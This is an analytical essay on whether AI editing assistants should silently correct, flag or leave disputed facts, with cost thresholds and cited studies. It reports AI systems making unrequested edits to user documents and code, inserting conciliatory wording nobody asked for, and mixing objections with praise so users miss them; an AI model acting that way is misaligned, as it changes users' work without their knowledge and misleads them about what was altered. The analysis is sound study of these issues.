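The wrong cutoff dates that models gave Pęzik and colleagues tended to be too early, by nine months for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model has today's date, this error makes it more likely to accept new names, because it overestimates how out of date it is. If it instead treats its supposed cutoff as the present, the error makes it even more likely to doubt recent news.

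The model's release date is a useful check because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out, the training data can't be newer than the release. A model released eight months ago has stored knowledge that is at least eight months old.

Models can also fail to account for time passing within a conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models considered the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search. They often didn't, and relied either too much or too little on what was already in the conversation. An author who returns to a draft after three weeks might therefore get objections based on an old search.

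None of these experiments tested whether a model that knows both dates can estimate how likely a particular fact is to have changed.

### Clues in the document

The estimate should depend heavily on how fast that kind of fact changes. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example from a cancer patient's records, in which a program learned from data how long each kind of entry stays current. It learned 4 days for blood pressure, 98 days for a treatment, and 3,847 days for a gene mutation, which is effectively permanent. Putting 98 days into the formula for office holders gives only about a 6% chance that a treatment is still the same after nine months, so a model with nine-month-old information should almost never use it to dispute a new treatment.

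When a model and a document disagree about a fact that can't change, which one is more likely to be right depends only on how reliable the model and the author are. Suppose the author is wrong about 1% of such facts. If the fact is famous and the model gets it wrong one time in 1,000, the document has only about a 9% chance of being right. If the fact is the year a village built its water tower, which the model might get wrong 40% of the time, the document has about a 98% chance of being right.

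Models seem to have some sense of which facts change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found that six models' confidence differed between changeable and unchangeable facts. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) improved calibration by predicting how long each fact would stay true and discarding the ones likely to be out of date. Both papers are old, but the idea should still work.

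The document's date also matters. An author writing after the model's cutoff could know about changes that the model can't. If the document is from 2022, a different director's name may have been right then, and changing it to Brandt's would be a mistake. If the document has no date, mentions of several events the model doesn't recognize suggest that it is recent.

An author who is close to the facts is less likely to get them wrong. An agency's press officer almost certainly knows who the director is, while a travel blogger may have copied the name from an old page. But the press officer may be less reliable on whether the agency's new dam is popular.

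Precise details help most when they explain why the model has a different answer. "Marsh took over from Tomas Brandt on November 3" shows that the author knows about Brandt. Suppose such a sentence is 30 times as common in reports of real appointments as in mistaken ones. Even if the author's error rate were 20%, the document's chance of being right would rise from 49% to about 97%. A precise figure on its own is weaker evidence, because an author can copy a figure to two decimal places from the wrong row of a table.

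Consistency is also easy to overrate. If a report names Marsh five times, the name probably isn't a typo. But the five mentions aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because an author who was mistaken about the director would make the same mistake each time.

### Errors that don't depend on recent knowledge

The faulty unit conversion and the contradictory floor counts in Bayer's Wikipedia test were errors regardless of what had happened since the model's cutoff. The same is true of a budget said to rise "12%, from 38 million to 40 million", since that rise is about 5%. A model can flag such errors confidently however old its training data is, though it may be unable to determine which number to change. It should also allow for rounding, since percentages that add up to 101 may all be correct.

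Some calculations depend on today's date. Suppose the report says Marsh is 52 and was born in 1974, which is possible in December 2026. A model that assumes it is still 2025 would calculate that she is at most 51, and might "correct" her age.

### The danger of always deferring

An assistant that always trusted the document would never make a wrong correction, but it would also leave every error, hoax and planted falsehood in place. This is a serious problem because models already accept a lot of false information. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes a test in which researchers gave six chatbots 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a lab test called "serum neurostatin". The chatbots gave false information about these details 50% to 82% of the time.

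The appearance of a document can make this worse. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study, with more than a million prompts, in which researchers placed false medical claims in hospital notes and social media discussions. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than social media conversations did. Real discharge notes probably are more reliable than social media, so some extra trust makes sense. But anyone can imitate the style of a hospital or government agency, and a hoaxer can invent an exact appointment date.

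Planted falsehoods raise the error rate in the office-holder calculation. If one document in 20 were a hoax that named a false new director, the error rate would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the chance that a new name was right would fall from 95% to about three-quarters. An assistant should therefore trust an anonymous web page less than a report its user wrote, even if the two look the same.

A model also can't rely on falsehoods looking absurd, because small errors are easier to miss, like the 45 mg dose that GPT-4o accepted. *When to Trust Context* (2025) found that models were especially likely to accept false statements on subjects they knew little about. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) warns that false text can also raise a model's confidence in a false answer, so asking the model afterwards how sure it is may not help.

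Models can weigh a document against their own knowledge more carefully when asked. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models true and false texts, including real Reddit posts with factual mistakes. In one method, the model answered once from its own knowledge and once from the text, then reasoned about which answer to trust. In another, the researchers only warned the model that the text might be wrong. Methods of this kind raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 24.2 points compared with just giving it the text.

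However, half of the texts in that test were false, because the researchers paired every question with one true text and one false one. A much smaller share of the statements in a professional report are false, so the same suspicion could introduce more errors than it fixes.

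## What happens after a wrong correction?

Suppose an assistant returns the water agency report to its author on a Monday. It has either silently replaced Marsh's name with Brandt's, or kept Marsh's name and added a note saying, "The director appears to be Tomas Brandt. Please check." The assistant is equally wrong about the director in both cases. The author plans to show the report to a colleague, publish it on Wednesday and later copy parts of it into a funding application.

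### The same mistake, silent and flagged

| Stage | After a silent correction | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The author gets the report back | The author has to spot one changed name in the whole text | The author reads the note and can reject it in seconds |
| A colleague reviews it | The colleague sees only Brandt's name, and may remember him as director | The colleague sees Marsh's name, and the note if it is still there |
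| Publication | The report is false | The report is true, unless the author accepted the proposal |
| Later use | The funding application repeats the error | There is nothing to undo |

The author is the most likely to notice the change, but only by rereading the sentence, which someone who asked for comma fixes may not do. The colleague is less likely to notice, having never seen the original. A second AI assistant with a similar training cutoff could be the worst reviewer, because it would probably approve Brandt's name and might object to Marsh's if the author put it back.

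On Monday, undoing the change is easy if the author has kept the original, because a word processor can list the differences between the two versions. But if the assistant reworded most of the sentences, the change to Brandt's name is one entry in a list of hundreds. The same problem occurs in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that leading models asked to fix a bug often changed substantially more code than the fix needed, for example by adding checks or restructuring calculations. Many of these repairs worked, so a programmer who only ran the tests would have no reason to look at the extra changes.

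Restoring the name may not be enough either. If the report called Marsh the first woman to run the agency, the assistant may have deleted that claim to keep the text consistent. The author then has to find and reverse every edit that depended on the wrong name, and keep the good ones. It is unclear how well assistants can help with this. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) introduces a test of editing office files, but it lists a similar task only as a future extension. In that task, the assistant would remove one approved change, keep another and recalculate whatever depends on them.

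After Wednesday, the author needs a correction notice, which people who quoted the report may not see. An AI assistant that looks up the appointment a month later may also find the published report and treat it as new evidence for Brandt.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents, gives a rough idea of how much it matters that a failure is visible. Some agents opened web pages themselves, while others left this to a helper and saw only its final answer. When a website refused access to a page, the agents working alone still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52–54% for those using a helper. The paper suggests that hiding the error from the main agent may have contributed to the gap. Although a blocked page differs from a wrong correction, a colleague who receives a silently edited report also can't see what went wrong.

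### Why the replacement looks right

A language model's errors can be harder to spot than typing errors, which usually look odd. The model chooses likely words, so its errors tend to look normal. The wrong name, "Tomas Brandt", is spelled correctly, fits the sentence and is familiar to anyone who follows the agency. The false sentence looks more plausible than the true one to a reader who hasn't heard about the new appointment.

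Most of the text around the error is also fine. Danjou argues in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation* that human reviewers are especially bad at catching rare mistakes in normal-looking output. This is a software developer's opinion without data, but it seems right.

AI reviewers also disagree about small changes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 whether rewriting complaints in the styles of different kinds of people had changed a material fact. Both models caught at least 98% of the edits meant to strengthen or weaken a complaint. On the ordinary rewrites, Claude reported a material change in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. At least one model objected to 13.2% of these rewrites, but both objected to only 1.8%. A clean verdict from a single AI reviewer therefore gives an author little assurance that the facts are unchanged.

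A finished document can also hide the assistant's disagreement. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examined 197 documents that several models wrote for users, including letters about rehiring someone, after conversations that had sometimes favoured a different decision. It found unrequested changes in 71 of them (36%). DeepSeek almost never refused to write a letter, but it put apologies, self-blame or conciliatory wording into 28 of its 44 documents. Most of the changes across the models concerned tone or framing, so they were not wrong corrections. But users would easily miss either kind of change because they still received the letter they asked for.

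### Who is responsible?

The published report has the author's name on it and no trace of the assistant's edit. A reader who knows about Marsh will conclude that the author didn't check who runs the agency. The error is also unfair to Brandt, who is now named as approving a plan he had nothing to do with. If the plan is unpopular, he may well complain, and the author may be unable to explain where his name came from.

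Blaming the AI for a wrong correction is unlikely to be much of a defence. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, lists the consequences of AI errors, including sanctions in over 2,000 court cases and refunds such as the one from the consulting firm Deloitte. The source is a newsletter, and such cases mostly involve invented material, such as citations of nonexistent court rulings. But the lawyers were responsible for what they filed, however it was drafted, and a court would probably treat an unnoticed AI edit the same way.

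An author who accepts a wrong flag is responsible too. The difference is that this author had a chance to check.

### Twenty edits in a row

Writers often put a document through an assistant many times. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what this does to the content. Their test, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and Python code to recipes and music notation. They ran it on 19 models.

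Scoring an edit usually requires a reference answer. The three Microsoft researchers avoided needing one by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one pair, the model split a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merged them back into a single file in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original accounts. After each of the ten pairs (20 interactions in total), a program scored the content against the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

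| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The first three models in the table did best, degrading about 25% of the content on average by the end. The average for all 19 models was about 50%.

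The decline was less steady than the averages suggest. About 80% of the total damage came from the "large losses" in the table, which are drops of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. Many other pairs left the document almost intact, so an author who carefully checked the first few edits and found nothing wrong could easily stop checking too soon.

The results depended heavily on the type and length of the document. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept the content essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

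These figures cover all damage to the documents, not just wrong corrections. Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deletion, where content disappeared, and corruption, where it remained but was wrong. The strongest models mostly corrupted content. But a corrupted entry could come from a copying slip, a misread instruction or a mistaken belief about a fact, and the test doesn't separate these causes. It would even count correcting a real error in the original as damage. Replacing one name would presumably lower the score by far less than 10 points in most documents, so wrong corrections probably explain only a small part of the 25%.

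The test still shows how errors persist. Each session started from the previous session's output, without the original, so a model had no source it could use to restore a lost fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found a similar drift in how certain a text sounds. Models' versions had shifted further towards certainty after five successive rewrites than after one. In clinical texts, passages that had become more certain tended to stay that way. Changing "may" to "is" can make a true statement false without changing any names or numbers.

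Microsoft's later note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking. It adds that commercial products can include safeguards that the test's simple set-up lacked. The models are also improving quickly. The final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are dated 16 months apart.

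DELEGATE-52 does not seem to have been rerun on today's models, and the 25% figure may well be too high for them. The closest test is *WordEval* (2026), from November, which examined eight AI systems that edit Microsoft Word documents. It found that many still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. Its tasks check whether a system carries out Word's own operations properly, so the results can't be converted into a new figure for DELEGATE-52.

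### When people believe a wrong flag

Flagging a statement doesn't change the text, but it can change what the author believes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that measured this effect on readers of political news. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 published headlines, half of them true. Some also saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline. About half of the participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest decided whether they would share them.

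ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. Compared with participants who saw no fact checks, those who saw ChatGPT's were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had called false, and about 9 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about. This suggests that an unsure verdict may be worse than no verdict. Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks by humans improved it by 18 points.

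The model is long obsolete, and today's models would make fewer such mistakes. In the experiment, 18 of ChatGPT's 22 "false" verdicts were right, but only because half the headlines were false. With the same error rates on a report in which 2% of the statements were false, only about 8% of its "false" verdicts would be right.

Authors know more about their subject than people judging unfamiliar headlines do about theirs. An author who met Marsh last week won't believe that Brandt is still the director. But a long report also contains facts that its author copied from old notes and can't remember checking, and those are easier to doubt.

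Expertise doesn't fully protect people from an AI's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore its advice.

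Tracked changes fall somewhere between a silent correction and a flag. The word processor marks each edit, and the author can accept or reject it. This works well for ten edits. With 200, nearly all of them commas and small improvements in wording, the author may well click "accept all" and never see the change to Marsh's name. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often authors accept false facts this way. Even careful checking can fail. Bayer looked into each of ChatGPT's objections to Wikipedia articles and may still have accepted a false alarm about the fourpence.

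### Flags that readers miss

A flag works only if the author understands it as an objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) shows how often models make this difficult. The researchers gave seven models requests that contained false statements, in five languages, but asked for something else. For example, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to a statement that happened to be false.

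The models objected in 65.3% of their replies to such requests. But 29.4% of all replies mixed an objection with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the share was 60.1%. The agreement usually came first. Many objections were indirect, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any objection.

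The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. The participants rated how accurate a false statement was, read a reply, listed search terms they would use from it, and rated the statement again.

| Type of reply | English speakers who then rated the statement inaccurate | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objection, no agreement | 28.7% | 28.6% |
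| Explicit objection, no agreement | 46.7% | 43.8% |

*Percentages of ratings, not of people*

Even after an explicit objection, people rated the false statement inaccurate less than half the time. Only explicit objections reliably moved English and German speakers' beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect, and the study doesn't establish why they differed.

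The participants were looking for search terms, so they had little reason to read for errors. An author who has asked for smoother prose has similarly little reason to look for them. If a reply begins by praising the report's clear structure and only mentions in its ninth paragraph that "readers may associate the role with Tomas Brandt", the author may miss the flag.

If the author misses a mistaken flag, the report keeps Marsh's name and no harm is done. But the author has no way to miss only the mistaken flags. If the report had named the wrong director, the author would have missed the same politely worded flag and left the error in, and the assistant could still have pointed to its warning afterwards.

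### Too many warnings

Clear flags cause a different problem when there are too many of them. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Overriding an alert is often right, since many don't apply to the patient, but the danger is that doctors get used to dismissing them.

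In a study of alert fatigue among primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient reduced it further.

An AI assistant could easily produce the same reaction. The assistant in the earlier example checks text in which 1% of statements are false, and is right about only 20% of the statements it doubts. If it flags every statement it doubts, there is about a one in nine chance that the first ten flags are all wrong. After that, most people would only glance at the eleventh. These interruptions and lapses of attention are the main argument for silent correction, and any fair comparison has to include them.

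### How gene names became dates

Ordinary software has been making silent wrong corrections for decades. The best-documented case is Microsoft Excel, which converts anything that looks like a date into one. Most people want this when they type "2 Sept", but Excel also changed SEPT2, biologists' short name for the gene septin 2, to "2-Sep".

Zeeberg and colleagues warned in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) that Excel was converting gene names to dates. They pointed out that the change was irreversible because Excel replaced the stored text instead of just displaying it differently. The genes MARCH1 and MARC1 both became "1-Mar", so nobody could tell from the cell alone which one the researcher had entered.

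The warning didn't solve the problem. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined the spreadsheets that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had corrupted names. A follow-up, *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (Abeysooriya and colleagues, 2021), found such errors in 30.9% of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020. The follow-up covered a much wider range of journals, so the two percentages may overstate how much the problem grew, but it clearly hadn't gone away. The researchers, reviewers and journals had all had a chance to notice the errors.

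These errors should have been easier to find than Brandt's name. A date looks strange in a list of genes, and a short program can search for all of them. When a language model makes a wrong correction, it replaces a name with another plausible name, and it may do so in one document but not in the next, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.

In 2020, the committee that approves the names of human genes announced that it had renamed the genes whose names Excel converted to dates, so that SEPT2 became SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. In 2023, 19 years after the first warning, Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion.

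## When is a silent correction worth more than a flag?

A flag takes up the author's time even when the assistant is right, and the author may wrongly dismiss it. Silent correction avoids both problems, so it would be the better way to make the text accurate if assistants were always right. The choice therefore depends largely on how often they are wrong.

### Scoring the options

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
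|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the correction is right | varies |
| B | Gain from fixing an error | 1 |
| D | Damage from spoiling a true statement | 1 |
| a | Chance that the author accepts a right flag | 0.9 |
| w | Chance that the author accepts a wrong flag | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of reading a flag | 0.02 |

The values are illustrative. The experiments on how people respond to flags suggest that a and w vary a lot with the reader and the wording. A c of 0.02 means that the burden of reading 50 flags equals the benefit of fixing one error.

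Leaving the text alone scores 0, and the other options score whatever they add or destroy compared with that.

Silent correction = pB − (1 − p)D

Flag = paB − (1 − p)wD − c

A flag does good if the assistant is right and harm if it is wrong, but only when the author accepts it. The author has to spend time reading it either way.

A flag beats leaving the text alone when its score is above zero. Solving for p gives

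p > (c + wD) / (aB + wD)

which is 0.22/1.10, or 0.20, with the example values.

Silent correction has two advantages over a flag. It makes the right corrections that the author would have dismissed, worth p(1 − a)B, and it saves the reading cost c. Its disadvantage is that it also makes the wrong corrections that the author would have stopped, which costs (1 − p)(1 − w)D. The advantages are larger when

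p > ((1 − w)D − c) / ((1 − a)B + (1 − w)D)

which is 0.78/0.90, or about 0.87.

With these values, the assistant should leave a statement alone if its correction has less than a 20% chance of being right, flag it between 20% and 87%, and correct it silently only above 87%. If spoiling a true statement does three times as much harm as fixing an error does good (D = 3), the thresholds rise to 41% and 95%. A D of 3 seems reasonable for the director's name in a water agency's report, since a wrong name there would embarrass the author far more than an old typo would.

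### How wrong corrections change the ranking

| p | Silent, D = 1 | Flag, D = 1 | Silent, D = 3 | Flag, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.832 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.17 | −0.66 | −0.03 | −2.32 | −0.37 |

An assistant that is always right should correct silently. If 68% of its corrections are right, the share of ChatGPT's objections to Wikipedia articles that Bayer confirmed, flagging is much better than silent correction. At 17%, about the average precision of three large models without search in the test by Kai and colleagues, silent correction does serious damage. The assistant should then leave the text alone, because even flagging makes it slightly worse when the author accepts too many of the wrong flags.

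The second row comes from *To Err Is Human* (2025), which examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them. That rate, 0.83, is good but falls just short of the 0.87 needed for silent correction.

None of these three figures measures p exactly. The 0.68 and the 0.832 are probably too high because they don't measure whether the proposed replacement was right, and the 0.17 is probably too low because it includes needless style edits as failures.

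Flagging is also safer when the assistant is unsure of p. With the example values, flagging when a silent correction would have been better loses at most 0.12, while correcting silently at p = 0.17 loses 0.66. If the assistant believes p is 0.95 when it is actually 0.68, it corrects silently and scores 0.36 instead of the 0.53 it would have scored by flagging.

An average p can hide large differences between kinds of objection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on papers without planted errors. A panel judged 3% of the strongest models' general objections clearly false, compared with 30% of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of their mathematical objections to machine-learning papers. An assistant that could sort its objections this way would do somewhat better. Suppose half of its corrections have a p of 0.95 and the other half 0.41, for an average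 of 0.68. If it corrects the first half silently and flags the second, it averages 0.57 per correction, compared with 0.53 if it flags everything.

The lower threshold depends mainly on w. If the author never accepted a wrong flag (w = 0), flagging would be worthwhile at any p above about 0.02, because the only remaining loss would be the effort of reading the flag. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a tool that looks for factual errors in peer reviews. In a collection where 4.8% of review comments contained an error, about 10–14% of the tool's flags were right, two to three times the rate for random flags. A conference official who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error in the reviews of 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one. With a w of 0.2, a flag with a p of 0.12 loses 0.09. If the official checks every flagged point against the paper and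 never accepts a wrong flag, the same flag gains 0.09.

### Earlier theory

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to decide goes back to Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). It treated the machine reading of printed characters as a decision problem with costs set in advance, in which the machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors fall as rejections rise under the best possible rule.

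Chow's rule, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets it out, is to decline when the expected loss from the best answer is greater than the cost of declining. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that query medical databases, uses a simple version. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and declining to answer scores 0, so the agent should answer only if

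p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This is the comparison between silent correction and leaving the text alone, with B = 1 and D = λ. The threshold is 0.5 if D is 1 and 0.75 if D is 3.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, but the value of a flag also depends on what the author does with it. Research on "learning to defer", which *UtilityBench* (2026) describes briefly, accounts for the performance of the expert who takes over the case. Here, a and w measure that performance.

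The closest precedent for the three-way choice is LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft email assistant described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). LookOut read incoming messages and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, which depend on whether the user wanted the service and whether the program acted. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the threshold for acting is the probability at which they cross.

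Asking adds a third line. An unwanted question annoys the user less than an unwanted calendar, but a question is less useful when the user wants the calendar. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting. This creates one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. The lines for editing follow the same pattern. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score for a flag rises from −0.22 to 0.88, and the score for a silent correction rises from −1 to 1.

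The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A rushed user loses more when the program does nothing, which lowers it. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves, and an editing assistant could do the same. But a LookOut user saw the unwanted calendar and could close it, while someone whose report is silently edited may never find out about the change.

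All of these rules depend on p, and a model's confidence is often a poor estimate of it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in its training data, for example because the world has changed since. Marsh's appointment calls for novelty rejection, because a model that is 99% sure of Brandt would pass any of the thresholds above.

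One of the surveyed designs could help with this. It places a separate filter in front of the model that does not use the model's confidence. For an editing assistant, the filter could rule out silent changes to the names of current office holders. Such filters are simple and transparent, but they often perform worse than filters that can learn from the model's mistakes.

Telling a model the threshold may not work either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models under a scoring rule that meant they should answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a prompt line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made them decline more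 often, lowered the share by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct.

Larger models probably do better. In an earlier study that Moon cites, four frontier models declined more questions as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by declining every question. An author who writes "correct silently only if you are 87% sure" may therefore get fewer corrections without getting the right ones.

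### Checking first

The assistant can also look the fact up before choosing. Suppose the check always gives the right answer but lowers the score by k. The assistant then fixes every real error and leaves every true statement alone, so it scores pB − k. The check is worth making if k is less than the difference between pB and the best score available without checking.

| p | Best option without a check | Its score | Most that a perfect check is worth |
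|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Leave alone | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | Leave alone or flag | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.68 | Flag | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | Correct silently | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Correct silently | 1.00 | 0 |

*B = D = 1*

The check is worth most at 0.20, where leaving the statement alone and flagging it are equally good. It is worth less as the assistant becomes more certain, provided the certainty is justified. It is worth more when mistakes do more harm. With D = 3, a perfect check at p = 0.68 is worth 0.28 instead of 0.15. A web search takes an assistant a few seconds, so the benefit of checking will often outweigh the time it takes.

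Real searches sometimes find nothing or find an outdated page. Suppose a search supports 90% of right corrections but also 5% of wrong ones. If p starts at 0.68, support from the search raises it to 0.97, which is enough for a silent correction. Without support, p falls to 0.18, and the assistant should leave the text alone. This policy scores 0.60 before any deduction for searching, so the search is worth about 0.07, less than half as much as a perfect one.

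If the original objection was weak, with p starting at 0.17, support from the same search raises p only to 0.79. That isn't enough to justify a silent change, so the assistant should still flag the statement and let the author decide.

Asking the author is another way to check. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. It also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked.

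In tests with simulated users, asking first often added nothing when the users could easily correct the result afterward. But those users saw the answer and knew what they wanted, and an author has to notice a changed name before correcting it. The finding is therefore better evidence for changing the text and clearly reporting the change than for changing it silently, at least where the change is easy to undo.

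OpenAI's advice on unclear requests involves a similar trade-off. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI advises assistants to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. Trivial questions waste the user's time, but some wrong assumptions lead to actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a text message to the wrong person.

### When the replacement is also false

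The corrections discussed so far either fixed an error or made a true statement false. An assistant can also spot a real error and replace it with another, as ChatGPT would have done with the red-billed quelea's arrival on Réunion.

Suppose that 60% of an assistant's corrections are right, 20% make a true statement false and 20% replace one false statement with another. If the first kind scores 1, the second scores −1 and the third scores, say, −0.2 for making the error look checked, then silent correction scores an average of 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.36.

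A flag does better because the author may look into the problem and find the right answer. If that happens for half of the bad replacements, and the author accepts the assistant's version for another 30%, flagging scores about 0.57. If the assistant had correctly fixed every real error it spotted, silent correction would have scored 0.60 and flagging 0.66. The bad replacements therefore lower the score by 0.24 for silent correction but by only 0.09 for flagging, so an assistant that spots errors well but often fixes them wrongly should mostly flag them.

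### The same mistake in a thousand reports

Suppose 1,000 authors use the same assistant, and each mentions the water agency's director in a report. If the assistant's belief about the director has a 90% chance of being right, silent correction scores an average of 0.80 per report, slightly more than the 0.77 for a flag. But all 1,000 corrections depend on the same belief, so there is a 10% chance that the assistant spoils every report.

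If the assistant instead sends each author a wrong flag, and the authors decide independently, about 200 reports will name Brandt and 800 will name Marsh, so anyone who compares them will see that something is wrong. After silent correction, all 1,000 reports name Brandt, and comparing them will seem to confirm the error. Widespread errors are therefore more harmful per report than isolated ones. If that raises D to 3, silent correction scores 0.60 and flagging 0.73, so flagging is better at the same p.

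*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a more general result from 2021 by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because they all fail on the same cases. The gene names that Excel turned into dates are a simple example.

A second AI model is only a partly independent check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between pairs of models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Forecasting differs from editing, and some answers may have leaked into the training data. Still, agreement about Brandt between two assistants with similar cutoffs should raise p much less than agreement between two people who checked separately.

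### The case for silent correction

A flag isn't worth the trouble for a very small error. At the point where silent correction and leaving the text alone are equally good, p is D/(B + D). A flag can be the best option for some values of p only if it scores above zero at this point, which requires

c < (a − w) × BD / (B + D)

With B = D = 1, flagging can be the best option only if the author's reading effort is below 0.35, which is easy to satisfy. For a trivial slip with B = D = 0.05, the limit is 0.0175. The example value of 0.02 is above that, so flagging is never the best option, and the assistant should correct silently whenever p is above 0.5. For a doubled word or an obvious misspelling, p is close to 1, and few authors would want a separate note about each one.

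Some slips matter more than they seem to. Kai and colleagues describe a medical text that misspelled "urethritis". Models often fixed the spelling but missed the larger error in the diagnosis, since the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Silently fixing the spelling in such a text removes a visible sign that the writer was careless about the diagnosis.

The factor (a − w) measures how well the author can tell right flags from wrong ones. If a and w are equal, flagging is never the best option. For an author who clicks "accept all", both are 1, and the text ends up the same as with silent correction. For an author who dismisses every flag, both are 0, and the text stays unchanged. In both cases, the author also has the bother of dealing with the flags.

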